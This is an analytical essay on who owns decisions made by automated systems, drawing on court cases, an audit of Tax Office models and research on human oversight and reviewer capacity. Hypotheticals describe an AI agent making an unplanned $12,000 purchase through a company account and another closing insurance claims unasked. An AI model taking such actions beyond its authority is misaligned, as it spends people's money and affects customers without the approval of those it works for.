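People still make choices when a discretionary decision is automated. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, traces where those choices went in Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Caseworkers first judged individual files, then entered data into on-screen forms that guided their decisions. Finally, software processed ordinary cases from start to finish, and the caseworkers largely disappeared. The remaining staff designed the system, managed its output or answered questions from the public. Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had passed to the system designers and the legal and policy staff who translated the statute into software.

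Suppose a student grant is higher for students living away from home. A caseworker would decide about one student who sleeps at her parents' house four nights a week, while the designer of an automated system has to decide about all such students at once, perhaps by using the address on the population register. The designer's thinking is a mental process of a sort, but it takes place before the student has applied and without her file. The choice is also hard to challenge, because choosing the register as the test settles no individual's claim and so is normally not a decision in administrative law. The delegation that names who may refuse a grant probably doesn't mention programmers.

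Legislators also decide in advance for people they have never met, but they do it in public, and anyone can read the law they pass. An agency's business rules are often internal documents, so the royal commission into Robodebt recommended publishing them for independent experts to check.

Bovens and Zouridis wrote about agencies that process very large numbers of cases under precise rules, and their account fits newer systems less well. The designers of a scoring model choose its data and objective, but the Attorney-General's Department concedes that even the programmers may be unable to explain a particular result. When that happens, only part of the discretion has moved to the designers, and no one exercises the rest.

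### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

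An organisation could apparently avoid Article 22 by putting an employee at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of that gap in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, withheld the weightings as a trade secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

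The court held that producing the credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. The judges were also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer would have a right to an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but it would not have owed the customer an explanation under that rule.

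The judgment therefore places the decision with the organisation whose calculation determines the outcome in practice, even though a different organisation formally issues it. It leaves open how much reliance on the calculation counts as "strongly". A bank that refuses 97% of low scorers presumably qualifies, but it is much less clear whether one that refuses 70% does.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law and allows most automated decisions with significant effects, provided that people are told about them, can contest them and can obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling produced the result. The test can catch a clerk who approves everything, but it focuses on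 the last person in the process rather than on whoever produced the score. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but do not have to follow it.

Australian law requires less than either. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of substantially automated decisions they make that significantly affect people. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes Article 22 as more stringent than these reforms. A refused applicant can learn from a privacy policy that software may have been involved, but not who made the decision.

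### Three hard cases

Some programs apply a fixed eligibility rule, such as paying a benefit to anyone over 18 and rejecting everybody else. Legally this is the easy case, because Parliament made the choice and a deeming provision treats an official as having made each decision. Decision authority works reasonably well here without a human in each case, provided that the facts are right and the law has not changed since someone wrote the program. The welfare cancellations were in this category until Parliament changed one word of the law.

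Suppose a lender's staff follow an automated score in 980 out of 1,000 applications. Under the Australian approach, the employee who signs off generally makes the decision. The Attorney-General's Department lists several automated processes that only contribute to a decision, including one where a person approves the computer's recommendation without doing any analysis. It adds that some automation affects the final result so much that it may deserve the same safeguards as a full decision. Under *SCHUFA*, the score may be the decision. Under the new British test, who made the decision depends on what the employee did with the file.

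When employees follow a system's score in 980 of 1,000 cases, the 98% agreement rate doesn't show who is making the decisions. Good staff will mostly agree with a good score, and so will staff who never open the file. The 20 cases where they departed from the score are more informative. If the employees had found something the score did not include, such as an applicant's new job, they were probably deciding all along. If they were only correcting obvious data errors, it is hard to say what they contributed to the other 980. The employees have signing authority in either case, so an organisation chart would not show the difference.

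A marketing manager asks an AI agent to prepare a report on competitors and gives it access to the company's purchasing account. The agent finds that the best data is behind a paywall and buys a $12,000 annual subscription. The manager had not planned the purchase and had never heard of the supplier.

The company would probably have to pay. The supplier received an ordinary order from a genuine account, and under Australia's Electronic Transactions Act a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with programs that had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew and believed from when he wrote the software up to the time of the trades. That makes sense for a program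 that always gives the same output for the same input, but it helps much less with the subscription, which neither a programmer nor the manager considered buying.

Under the *Pintarich* majority's test, nobody decided to buy the subscription, but under Justice Kerr's test the company plainly did. The company's delegations may let a marketing manager spend $5,000, but they attach to positions, and an agent doesn't hold a position. The agent therefore had no formal authority to make the purchase. Its login had much the same effect, up to the payment limit on the account, which an IT administrator may have set for other reasons.

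### The organisation is liable anyway

Courts hold the organisation that uses the software responsible for the result. The usual example is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the discount after travel, as another page of the website explained, and it refused his claim.

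Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that the customer, Moffatt, could reasonably rely on it. He awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

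The objection is a good one. Moffatt didn't need to know whether the marketing department or a supplier had configured the chatbot. Companies have always acted through people, machines and paperwork, and the law has attributed the results to them without asking what each employee was thinking. An organisation that must pay for its software's mistakes also has a reason to sort out its internal arrangements, and it knows its own staff better than a court does. Pintarich might also have done better with this approach. On appeal he tried to add claims that the ATO's letter had created a contract or that the ATO could not go back on it. The judges refused because he had not raised them at trial, though Justice Kerr thought they were not without merit.

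But liability only settles who pays after somebody has complained and won. Rivers did not need to find out who at Air Canada had tested the chatbot's answers. His order required the airline to pay one customer, but did not require any employee to correct the chatbot or look for other passengers who had received the same advice. Few people will go to a tribunal over a fare, so at C$812 a case, paying the occasional claimant could easily be cheaper than investigating.

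The ATO had even less reason to act, since it won the case. The pressure came from the Senate, where Eric Abetz asked how taxpayers could rely on the ATO's letters. Neil Olesen, a senior official, replied that the ATO would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable. That required someone who knew what the templates contained, had the authority to change them, and was responsible for the accuracy of hundreds of letters. Neither the judgment nor a deeming provision would identify that person.

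## Why systems run as technology projects have no decision owner

Organisations usually introduce software such as the ATO's letter system through a technology project, which gives many named people specific jobs. But those jobs are to deliver the software and keep it running, and most end soon after launch.

### What each person in a project answers for

A technology project begins with a sponsor, a senior manager who argues for the money and answers for whether it was well spent. A project manager runs the work and answers for its scope, deadline and budget. A supplier or an in-house team builds what the requirements document describes. Before launch, testers check the software against those requirements, and a manager from the department that will use it signs a form accepting the software and approving its launch. The project manager then hands the software to a support team and closes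 the project. From then on, the system owner answers for uptime, security and running costs.

Running a system as a technology project works well for payroll. Staff notice a wrong payslip within hours, they know whom to call, and everyone agrees on what a right one looks like. It works less well for software that decides about customers or claimants, because the decisions continue after the project ends, sometimes for years. The acceptance test also defines "correct" as "matches the requirements", so if the requirements were wrong, or have become wrong since, the support team has no fault to repair. DEWR's testers had this problem when they checked the welfare system against business rules that still reflected the old law. Changing a requirement takes a change request, a budget and somebody who wants the change.

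Suppose a home insurer with 40,000 claims a year buys a claims-triage system. The software scores each claim from 0 to 100 on how likely it is that something is wrong with it. It pays claims below 30 the same day and passes those from 30 to 80 to a claims handler. For claims above 80, it sends the customer a letter asking for more evidence and closes the claim if they don't reply within 30 days.

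| Role | Answers for | A year after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor (chief operating officer) | Business case, budget | Sponsors another project |
| Project manager | Scope, deadline | Left at handover |
| Supplier | Software that meets the specification, response times in the contract | Still under contract |
| Data scientist | Accuracy on past claims before launch | Works on a pricing model |
| Claims manager | Signature on the acceptance form | Has a new job, and the successor has never seen the form |
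| Legal and privacy advisers | Assessment of the design | Have closed the file |
| System owner (IT manager) | Uptime, security, running costs | In post |
| Support desk | Repair of reported faults | In post |

Nobody in the table is accountable for whether the closed claims should have been closed, whether the 30-day rule is lawful under the policies the insurer sells, or whether the insurer still wants software to close claims.

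At launch, 4% of claims score above 80. The insurer sends 1,600 letters a year, a third of the customers don't reply, and the software closes about 530 claims. Nine months later, the insurer releases a phone app that compresses customers' photographs. The compression blurs some photographs, which the model treats as weak evidence, and the share of claims scoring above 80 rises to 7%. The insurer now sends 2,800 letters a year and the software closes about 930 claims, so the app causes roughly 400 more customers a year to lose their claims. At an average of $2,500 a claim, the insurer pays out $1 million less a year.

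Every measure in the table stays the same or improves. The software stays up, it costs no more to run, claims close faster and the sponsor's business case looks better than forecast. Customers know that something has gone wrong, but each sees only their own claim.

Promise Akwaowo works on AI governance and automation at Royal Mail Group. His article for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, describes a similar example, a claims process that assesses eligibility and answers within seconds. In his experience, organisations treat the software's output as the decision when it should be one input among several, and accountability then becomes "harder to locate". He recommends checkpoints at which staff review the evidence. These would help the insurer only if someone were responsible for deciding where they go and whether they still work.

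### Eight questions for the insurer

The project papers name people, and most of the names were correct on launch day. The table compares them with what an investigator would find a year later.

| Question | In the project papers | A year after handover |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the threshold at 80? | The project board | The supplier, as a default that the board never discussed |
| Who may change it? | The claims manager, by change request | Three IT administrators can; the new claims manager doesn't know it exists |
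| Who checks whether closed claims were bad ones? | The data scientist, after three months | Nobody, because the check slipped and the budget ran out |
| Who hears complaints about it? | Customer relations | Customer relations, which logs them as "customer did not send documents" |
| Who reviews it when the law or the policy wording changes? | No entry | Nobody |
| Who can explain one closed claim to the customer? | The supplier, on request | The supplier, for a fee, in 20 working days |
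| Who can switch it off? | The system owner | The system owner, who does so only for outages and security problems |
| Who decides whether the insurer still wants it? | The sponsor, at a benefits review | Nobody until the contract comes up for renewal |

The problem lasts because different people are able to check closed claims and switch the software off. The system owner can stop the software immediately but cannot tell a good closure from a bad one. The new claims manager could find out by reading 50 closed files, but has no access to the settings and no reason to open the files. Neither has everything a decision owner needs, which leaves a responsibility vacuum.

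The project papers went out of date because people changed jobs and the project that would have updated them had ended, which can happen without anyone being careless. An insurer can start filling in the right-hand column by phoning everyone named in the middle column and ruling out anyone who is surprised by the call.

### Fourteen models at the Tax Office

The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) examined the 14 AI models that the ATO put into use between July 2023 and May 2024. The ATO had 43 models of its own running at the time. Some ATO models pick out deduction claims for officers to review. Others act on taxpayers directly, such as by sending text messages or blocking online self-service so that people have to phone.

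Under the ATO's process, a data science lead decides whether a model is technically ready, a business lead decides whether to accept it, and the data scientists then submit an IT change request. The auditors found a recorded business approval for all 14 models, but no evidence that future users had formally tested any of them or that anyone on the business side had checked the results after launch. Staff had certified on checklists that the models' 33 earlier requirements documents were all "reviewed and accepted", but the auditors found approvals for only 18, and only eight of those had a sign-off from the business area.

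The ATO launched all 14 models as "standard" changes, its category for IT changes that are low-risk, predictable and repeatable. That may well describe installing a model, but it doesn't describe the model's effect on taxpayers. The ATO also had not done the annual reviews of its templates for such changes that its own rules require.

After launch, the data science branch monitors whether each model runs on schedule. It gives business areas no standard support, though it may agree to support a particular model. The branch also handles retirement, and it told the auditors that it might retire a model because a better one was available, the business found the output less useful, or because of the cost. It did not list harm to taxpayers as a reason, and the ATO had set no level of performance below which a model should be retired. The ATO could not show that it was tracking the effects of any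 of the 14 models on revenue, risk or staff time, or monitoring any of them for fairness.

The ATO reported results for its models that select deduction claims. Officers changed at least one claim in 97.86% of the closed cases picked by one model and 99.60% of those picked by the other. Those are good figures, but the regular reports left out the baseline from before August 2021, so readers couldn't tell how much the models had improved on the old method. The project sponsor approved the privacy assessment for these models about 11 months after the first one went live. The ATO's data ethics team twice asked the data scientists, who work in the same division, for an update on another assessment and got no reply.

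The audit found that business managers approved the models, and in most cases it found no sign that they had a continuing role after that. This does not prove that nobody owned the models. Auditors rely on documents, and a business manager may monitor a model for months without writing anything down. The ATO said that staff might have recorded some updates elsewhere. All 14 models had been in use for under a year, which is early for an evaluation, and roles were clear at the design stage for ten of them.

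The auditors recommended that the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) define accountabilities for individual models and systems, and the ATO agreed. In November 2024 it also named its Chief Data Officer as the accountable official under the government's AI policy. That official is responsible for carrying out the policy across the agency, not for what an individual model does. The policy also lets an agency split the role between several officials.

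This evidence comes from only one agency, the ATO, which the Australian National Audit Office chose as the first subject in a new line of audits. The audit office took some of its criteria from a guide to auditing machine learning by the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK, but that guide sets out what to look for and isn't evidence of another agency's practice. The nearest second case is the welfare penalty system at DEWR, which ran on fixed rules and had no AI. Deloitte found that nobody at the centre of DEWR had end-to-end responsibility for it.

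### Many hands, learning machines and empty posts

The insurer failed to assign anyone the continuing job of checking closed claims. Writers on automated decisions often explain such failures by the "problem of many hands" or the "responsibility gap" instead. The distinction matters because a new organisation chart does not fix all three problems.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) introduced the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Several people likewise contributed to the insurer's threshold. An engineer at the supplier chose the default, the data scientist tested it, the board accepted it and the claims manager signed. Each could say that the threshold would have been 80 anyway. Thompson rejects that excuse because if it excuses one person, it excuses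 all of them, and then no one is responsible.

In his later *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that a precise description of a failure often identifies a responsible person where a general one doesn't. No single employee caused 400 wrong closures, but somebody let the three-month check lapse. Where even a precise description identifies nobody, he would appoint overseers to answer from then on for the organisation's structure and for correcting its faults, though blame for past failures would remain spread across many people. He admits the irony that this means "creating more hands", though with more precise duties. The overseers must also be independent and well informed, and those aims conflict because the best information comes from colleagues they have grown close to.

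Matthias (2004) describes a different problem in *The responsibility gap*. We hold people responsible for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise. The operator of an ordinary machine takes over control from the maker by learning from the manual what the machine will do. This doesn't work for a machine that keeps learning. In one of his examples, an elevator in an office tower adjusts itself to the traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The maker couldn't have predicted it, and the operator did nothing wrong. Matthias adds that a system that learns by trial and error on the job has to make errors to learn. He contrasts such systems with older rule-based programs, whose contents anyone can inspect and correct.

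Nobody could have predicted the elevator's behaviour from an organisation chart. But the argument applies to fewer systems than its popularity suggests, because many models, including the insurer's, stop learning before launch. The data scientist could have run a thousand compressed photographs through the triage model before the app's release and seen the scores jump.

Even when a system does keep learning, being accountable in Bovens's sense is different from being to blame for one outcome. An owner who cannot foresee which claim the software will mishandle can still explain why the company uses it, how often it errs and what the company did after the last complaint. Matthias himself accepts that a maker might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning.

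A rough test separates the three causes. The cause was an empty post if naming one capable person on launch day, with time for the job and the power to change the settings, would probably have prevented the failure. The insurer's case easily meets this test. The welfare cancellations probably do too, since DEWR's policy and legal teams had each assumed that the other understood the problem. The elevator case does not, at least for the executive who missed the meeting.

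### When the system comes from several companies

The people in Thompson's problem of many hands mostly work for one government or one company. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that algorithmic systems are now increasingly produced and run by several organisations connected by flows of data. The insurer's supplier, for instance, might send customers' photographs to a cloud company's image-recognition service that the insurer doesn't know exists. If the cloud company improves its model, the insurer's scores can change overnight.

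Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how much of the chain any one participant can see. The insurer can see its supplier and the supplier can see the cloud company, but the cloud company doesn't know about the customer with the leaking roof. This is a problem for the law, according to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, because most proposed rules assume that somebody can control a system's inputs, structure or outputs, and often no single organisation can.

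This makes it harder to find out what went wrong and to divide the blame or the cost. It is a weaker excuse for having no decision owner, because the insurer still chooses whether to use the score, where to put the threshold and what happens above it. The insurer can also detect changes it can't see directly. If a member of staff runs the same 500 old claims through the system every Monday and the scores move, something in the chain has changed. In a contract, the insurer can ask for notice of new model versions, a right to stay on the old one for a while, and an explanation of individual scores. It may not get them, because a mid-sized insurer has little leverage over a large cloud company. Its decision owner then has to choose whether to use the service at all, and somebody should make that choice knowingly. The lenders that relied on SCHUFA's credit scores had the same choice, although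 they couldn't explain the scores to the people they refused.

### Agents with accounts and no owner

People often set up AI agents without a formal project. Suppose a claims handler at the same insurer sets up an agent to chase builders for their invoices. It runs under a shared account that can read the claims database, send email and mark claims as resolved. Six months later she moves to another department. When an employee leaves, human resources tells IT to close their accounts, but no similar process prompts anyone to ask whether an agent should still be running. The agent keeps sending emails and, when a builder replies that the job is finished, marks the claim as resolved without asking the customer.

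*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) treats the lack of a decision owner as a problem of identity management, the systems that record who may access what. It reports that companies have more than 80 machine identities (the accounts, keys and tokens that software uses to log in) for every human one. Agents also pass tasks and credentials to other agents, and organisations rarely assign accountability for these chains. Steps that are each within an agent's permissions can add up to an outcome that nobody authorised.

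The mechanism is plausible, but the ratio includes every service account and automated workflow, most of which never make decisions about people. Kurtz and Krawiecka also use "agent" loosely. They attribute the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which followed a faulty update to security software, to an "ungoverned automated agent". They also give no measurements to support their claim that most organisations can't say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm.

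A company should require an owner for every account, but for security purposes that owner is the person who renews the password and confirms each year that the access is still necessary. At the insurer, this would be an IT administrator, who could truthfully confirm that the agent needs its access to close claims. Someone in the claims department should decide whether the agent ought to be closing them.

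### What the surveys measure

Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 report confusion about who is in charge of AI. Pearl Meyer, a consultancy on executive pay and leadership, surveyed 108 executives and board members in February and March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), 90% of the board members said top executives and their direct reports were responsible for leading AI. The executives disagreed about who was accountable for AI strategy: 32% said the top team as a group, 27% individual business leaders, 22% the level below the top team, and 17% the heads of functions such as finance and legal. Because the survey covered only 108 people, one person's answer shifts these figures by a percentage point or more.

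A later Pearl Meyer survey asked whether it was consistently clear which executive or team made the decisions about AI. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that 34% of top executives said yes, compared with 53% of board members. No group had a lower figure than the top executives.

Job titles don't seem to settle who owns a decision. About 48% of respondents to a survey by the research firm Verdantix had a chief AI officer, but only 4% named that officer as the final decision-maker on major AI investments (*Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth*, 2026).

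The professional association IAPP (2025) asked which functions "have or will have additional responsibility for AI governance". Privacy came first with 57%, which is unsurprising because many IAPP members are privacy professionals, followed by legal (55%), security (53%) and IT (52%). The ten published percentages add up to 408, so organisations named about four functions on average. None of the ten is the department that uses the system to handle claims, make loans or hire people, with the possible exception of product development (25%).

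All these questions concern strategy, investment or a company-wide governance programme, not whether a named person answers for the decisions of a particular system while it is in use. Neither disagreement among executives about AI strategy nor a respected chief AI officer shows whether a company's models have owners. The surveys are decent evidence of confusion among executives, but they don't measure how many systems lack a decision owner. The ATO audit is better evidence on that point because it examined individual models, though it covers only one agency. Pearl Meyer and Verdantix also sell advice to the companies they describe as confused.

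### Companies that do name an owner

Some organisations do assign responsibility for more than delivering and running a system. Bank supervisors have long expected banks to name an owner for each of their models. *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), by the compliance assessor Schellman, reports that most companies in its research could easily name an owner for AI decisions. However, they were much less sure how far that ownership went or what would happen after an incident, and the owner was sometimes just the person who had approved the purchase. This resembles what happened at the ATO, where the business side signed before launch.

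Naming an owner may also change very little. Catalyst, a non-profit that studies workplace inclusion, argues that good governance of AI depends less on naming an owner than on building accountability into decision rights and performance reviews. Its evidence is a survey of 2,891 European leaders about inclusive culture, so it applies to AI only by analogy. If the insurer names its new claims manager "decision owner" but leaves the settings with IT, the threshold will stay at 80, nobody will read the closed files, and she will have to apologise for other people's mistakes. To do the job, she needs access to the closed claims, a few hours a month to read them, and the power to change the threshold or stop the letters.

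A technology lead is the right owner for many systems. The head of IT, for example, can answer for what the company's spam filter decides as well as for keeping it running. He knows what a mistake looks like, his colleagues complain to him directly when a message goes missing, and a mistake usually causes an hour's annoyance. Making a claims director sign for the filter would waste her time and teach everyone that such signatures mean nothing. A company with several hundred small automations couldn't give each one a senior owner anyway, and the Australian National Audit Office says governance should be proportionate to risk.

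The stakes of a program can rise while its software stays the same. Suppose the insurer's IT lead owns a small program that spots blurred photographs and invites customers to take another. That program doesn't need a claims director's oversight. A year later, a developer feeds the blur warning into the triage score, where it helps push claims over 80. The IT lead's program works as before, but it now affects which claims are closed, and he may not know.

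## Why checking individual decisions stops working at machine volume

The insurer could prevent wrong closures by having a claims handler approve each one. Even after the phone app raised closures to about 930 a year, the handler would review fewer than four per working day, which is about an hour's work at 15 minutes each. There were only about 36 unlawful welfare cancellations a month. In both cases one person could have checked every decision, so volume doesn't explain what went wrong.

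Some automated systems make thousands of decisions a day. Organisations often still rely on a person to approve each decision or check a sample, without working out how many cases that person can read.

### Authority without capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe software teams in which AI agents change the code, automated tests check each change and a human reviewer approves it. The reviewer can understand what she approves as long as decisions arrive no faster than she can properly examine them. When they arrive much faster, she still has to approve them all but can no longer understand most of them.

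The term "responsibility vacuum" comes from earlier research on AI in hospitals. Romanchuk and Bondar give it a formal definition for a decision D:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

A decision can be made when no person or body has both authority over it and the capacity to understand it. Someone can have authority over a decision without understanding it. Capacity means being able, in the time available, to work out what went into the decision, how the system processed those inputs and how the decision could have gone wrong. Expertise isn't enough, because an expert also needs time, attention and access to the original material.

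A reviewer with 2,000 cases and time for 24 has the capacity to understand any one case, but not all of them. Romanchuk and Bondar's definition seems to refer to capacity under the actual workload. On that reading, if she gives 24 cases proper attention, a vacuum exists for the other 1,976.

They call what happens to those cases "ritual review", in which reviewers keep signing off on decisions without understanding them. The approval log looks the same whether or not the reviewer understood the case. They think adding automated checks can make this worse, because a reviewer who sees ten green ticks beside a case will read the ticks instead of the file. Even if the checks are sound, confirming that every field on a form is complete doesn't show whether the refusal is right.

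Romanchuk and Bondar make a structural argument and present no measurements. They claim that review collapses once G exceeds τ × H, where τ (tau) is a threshold that varies with the complexity of the decisions and the reviewer's experience and tools. They give no value for τ and say they don't need one, because a large enough G will exceed τ × H for any fixed H. That follows from arithmetic, but whether review then collapses or only becomes less thorough as the queue grows depends on how people behave, so the claim of collapse needs evidence.

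Their conclusion also holds only if every decision needs its own recorded human approval, nobody owns decisions in batches, and the organisation prefers speed to thorough checking. They apply it only to decisions that are irreversible or costly to get wrong, such as a payment.

### Twenty-four cases a day

A reviewer who spends six hours a day on cases and needs 15 minutes for each can examine 24 a day. If the system produces 2,000 cases a day, the organisation can employ 84 reviewers, or it can give one reviewer all 2,000 and leave her 10.8 seconds for each, which is probably too little time to open the attachments.

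Better tools reduce the number of reviewers needed, but that number still grows with volume. If a good summary screen cuts the time per case from 15 minutes to five, the organisation still needs 28 reviewers, and it needs 56 if the volume doubles. The software can handle twice the volume for little more than the cost of the extra computing.

H may also shrink over time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code, and on average didn't make them significantly faster. A claims handler who has only ever approved the software's recommendations may likewise need much longer than 15 minutes to tell whether one is wrong.

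An organisation can also have a person review only the difficult cases. With one reviewer, the software would have to decide about 98.8% of cases and choose the right 24 to pass on. That choice is also an automated decision, and the reviewer never sees the cases the software got wrong with high confidence.

### What a sample can find

An organisation that can't check every case usually checks a sample. Suppose the software mishandles one case in 10,000, perhaps because of a rare combination of answers on a form. A random sample of 200 cases has about a 2% chance of including a mishandled one (1 − 0.9999^200). At 2,000 cases a day, the fault harms somebody every five days on average, or about 50 people in a working year.

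If a share p of cases is bad, a checker who wants a probability c of finding at least one bad case must sample ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p) cases, rounded up. Bodkin and colleagues publish the sample sizes for faults in 25%, 10% and 5% of cases. The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to rarer faults.

| Share of cases with the fault | Sample for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
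| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 23,025 | 46,050 |

Sampling finds common faults with little effort, but a reviewer who reads 24 files a day would need almost four working years to have a 90% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one case in 10,000.

The table assumes that the checker recognises every bad case she sees. If she recognises only a share d of them, p in the formula becomes p × d, so a hurried checker who notices one bad case in five needs a sample about five times as large. If she applies the same mistaken rule as the software, d is zero and no sample is large enough, even if every case is wrong. This is why quality checks missed the unlawful welfare cancellations.

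Random sampling is also poorly suited to finding faults in software, because a program tends to fail on one particular kind of case, whereas an officer's slips are scattered through the year. If a system refuses everybody with a one-letter surname, random samples might not include such an applicant for months. A tester who invented an applicant called Ms O would find the fault at the first attempt, but the tester would have to think of trying a one-letter surname.

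*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) addresses the similar problem of where to use a fixed budget of human checks when nobody knows which tasks the AI does badly. Its algorithm learns from each check where the next ones would be most useful. The evaluation used synthetic data and a survey, so it provides little evidence about decisions on claims or loans. The method would also learn nothing useful from a checker who makes the same mistake as the software.

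### Whether people correct the software

Even a reviewer with enough time has to notice when the software is wrong and then correct the error. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) compared 41 laws and policy documents that call for such oversight with research on whether people can provide it. He concluded that the vast majority of the evidence suggested they cannot.

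People tend to defer to automated advice, which researchers call automation bias. They miss a problem because no alert sounded, or they follow a wrong recommendation even though the evidence contradicts it. In one study that Green cites, London police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output did not remove the bias. Explanations often made it worse, because people could trust a wrong recommendation more when they saw a reason for it.

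People also reject good advice. American judges regularly override pretrial risk assessments, and Green reports that they mostly do so to detain defendants who were recommended for release, more often when the defendant is Black. An organisation that counts overrides as proof of careful oversight would rate these judges highly.

Later findings are more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a laboratory experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen in 2019, participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. A manager who compared only assisted and unassisted staff would conclude that the combination works, and would miss that people made the algorithm's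 predictions worse.

A judge, however, also has to weigh things that a risk score leaves out, and an experiment that marks only the prediction doesn't measure that. The same review covers a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies of risk tools in courts. With a tool, the odds of imprisonment were about 37% lower (odds ratio 0.63) and the odds of reoffending were about 15% lower. Those studies compare courts with and without a tool, so they don't show whether the judges caught the tool's mistakes.

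*BiasLab* (2026), which measures bias in language models, cites a hiring experiment in which people chose candidates with recommendations from an AI that favoured some races over others. In the worst result, they picked the candidates it favoured 90% of the time. Without AI assistance, people selected candidates from different groups at equal rates. This suggests that the participants would have chosen more fairly if they had ignored the recommendations, which they were free to do.

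*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI that they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is difficult to give such people useful help. Reviewers are normally in the same position, because an organisation is unlikely to use software that is usually wrong. After a hundred correct recommendations, a reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too, and that expectation makes an error harder to notice.

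Oversight has worked in some cases. Green cites an evaluation of a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to help child welfare staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. *Man and machine* describes a 2025 study in which some judges did better than the algorithm. A model with additional information predicted those judges' decisions more accurately and the weaker judges' decisions less accurately, which suggests that the better judges consistently used something the algorithm lacked. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly.

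According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), overseers need to know that they may override the system, practise on cases where it is known to be wrong, and see its confidence level when they decide. Overriding must also not harm their careers when managers measure them on speed. An organisation could meet all these sensible conditions for a reviewer with 24 cases a day. For a reviewer with 2,000, protecting her career is almost impossible, because any case she stops to examine puts her behind.

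### A company whose code tripled

The best measurements of what happens to reviewers as volume grows come from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company that put no limit on spending for AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to complete twice as many pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to the code that a colleague normally reviews. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

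By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
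| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total tripled, these percentages understate the growth in unreviewed pull requests and obscure the growth in careful reviewing. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number that no human reviewed rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number that drew a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so the company's staff as a whole were doing more careful reviewing than before.

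The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The reviewer seems to do a fixed amount of careful work and approve the rest with little scrutiny. This fits Romanchuk and Bondar's account of ritual review, but not their claim that review stops working altogether beyond a threshold. However, a doubled load may not have reached that threshold, and a reviewer who approves without comment may still have read every line.

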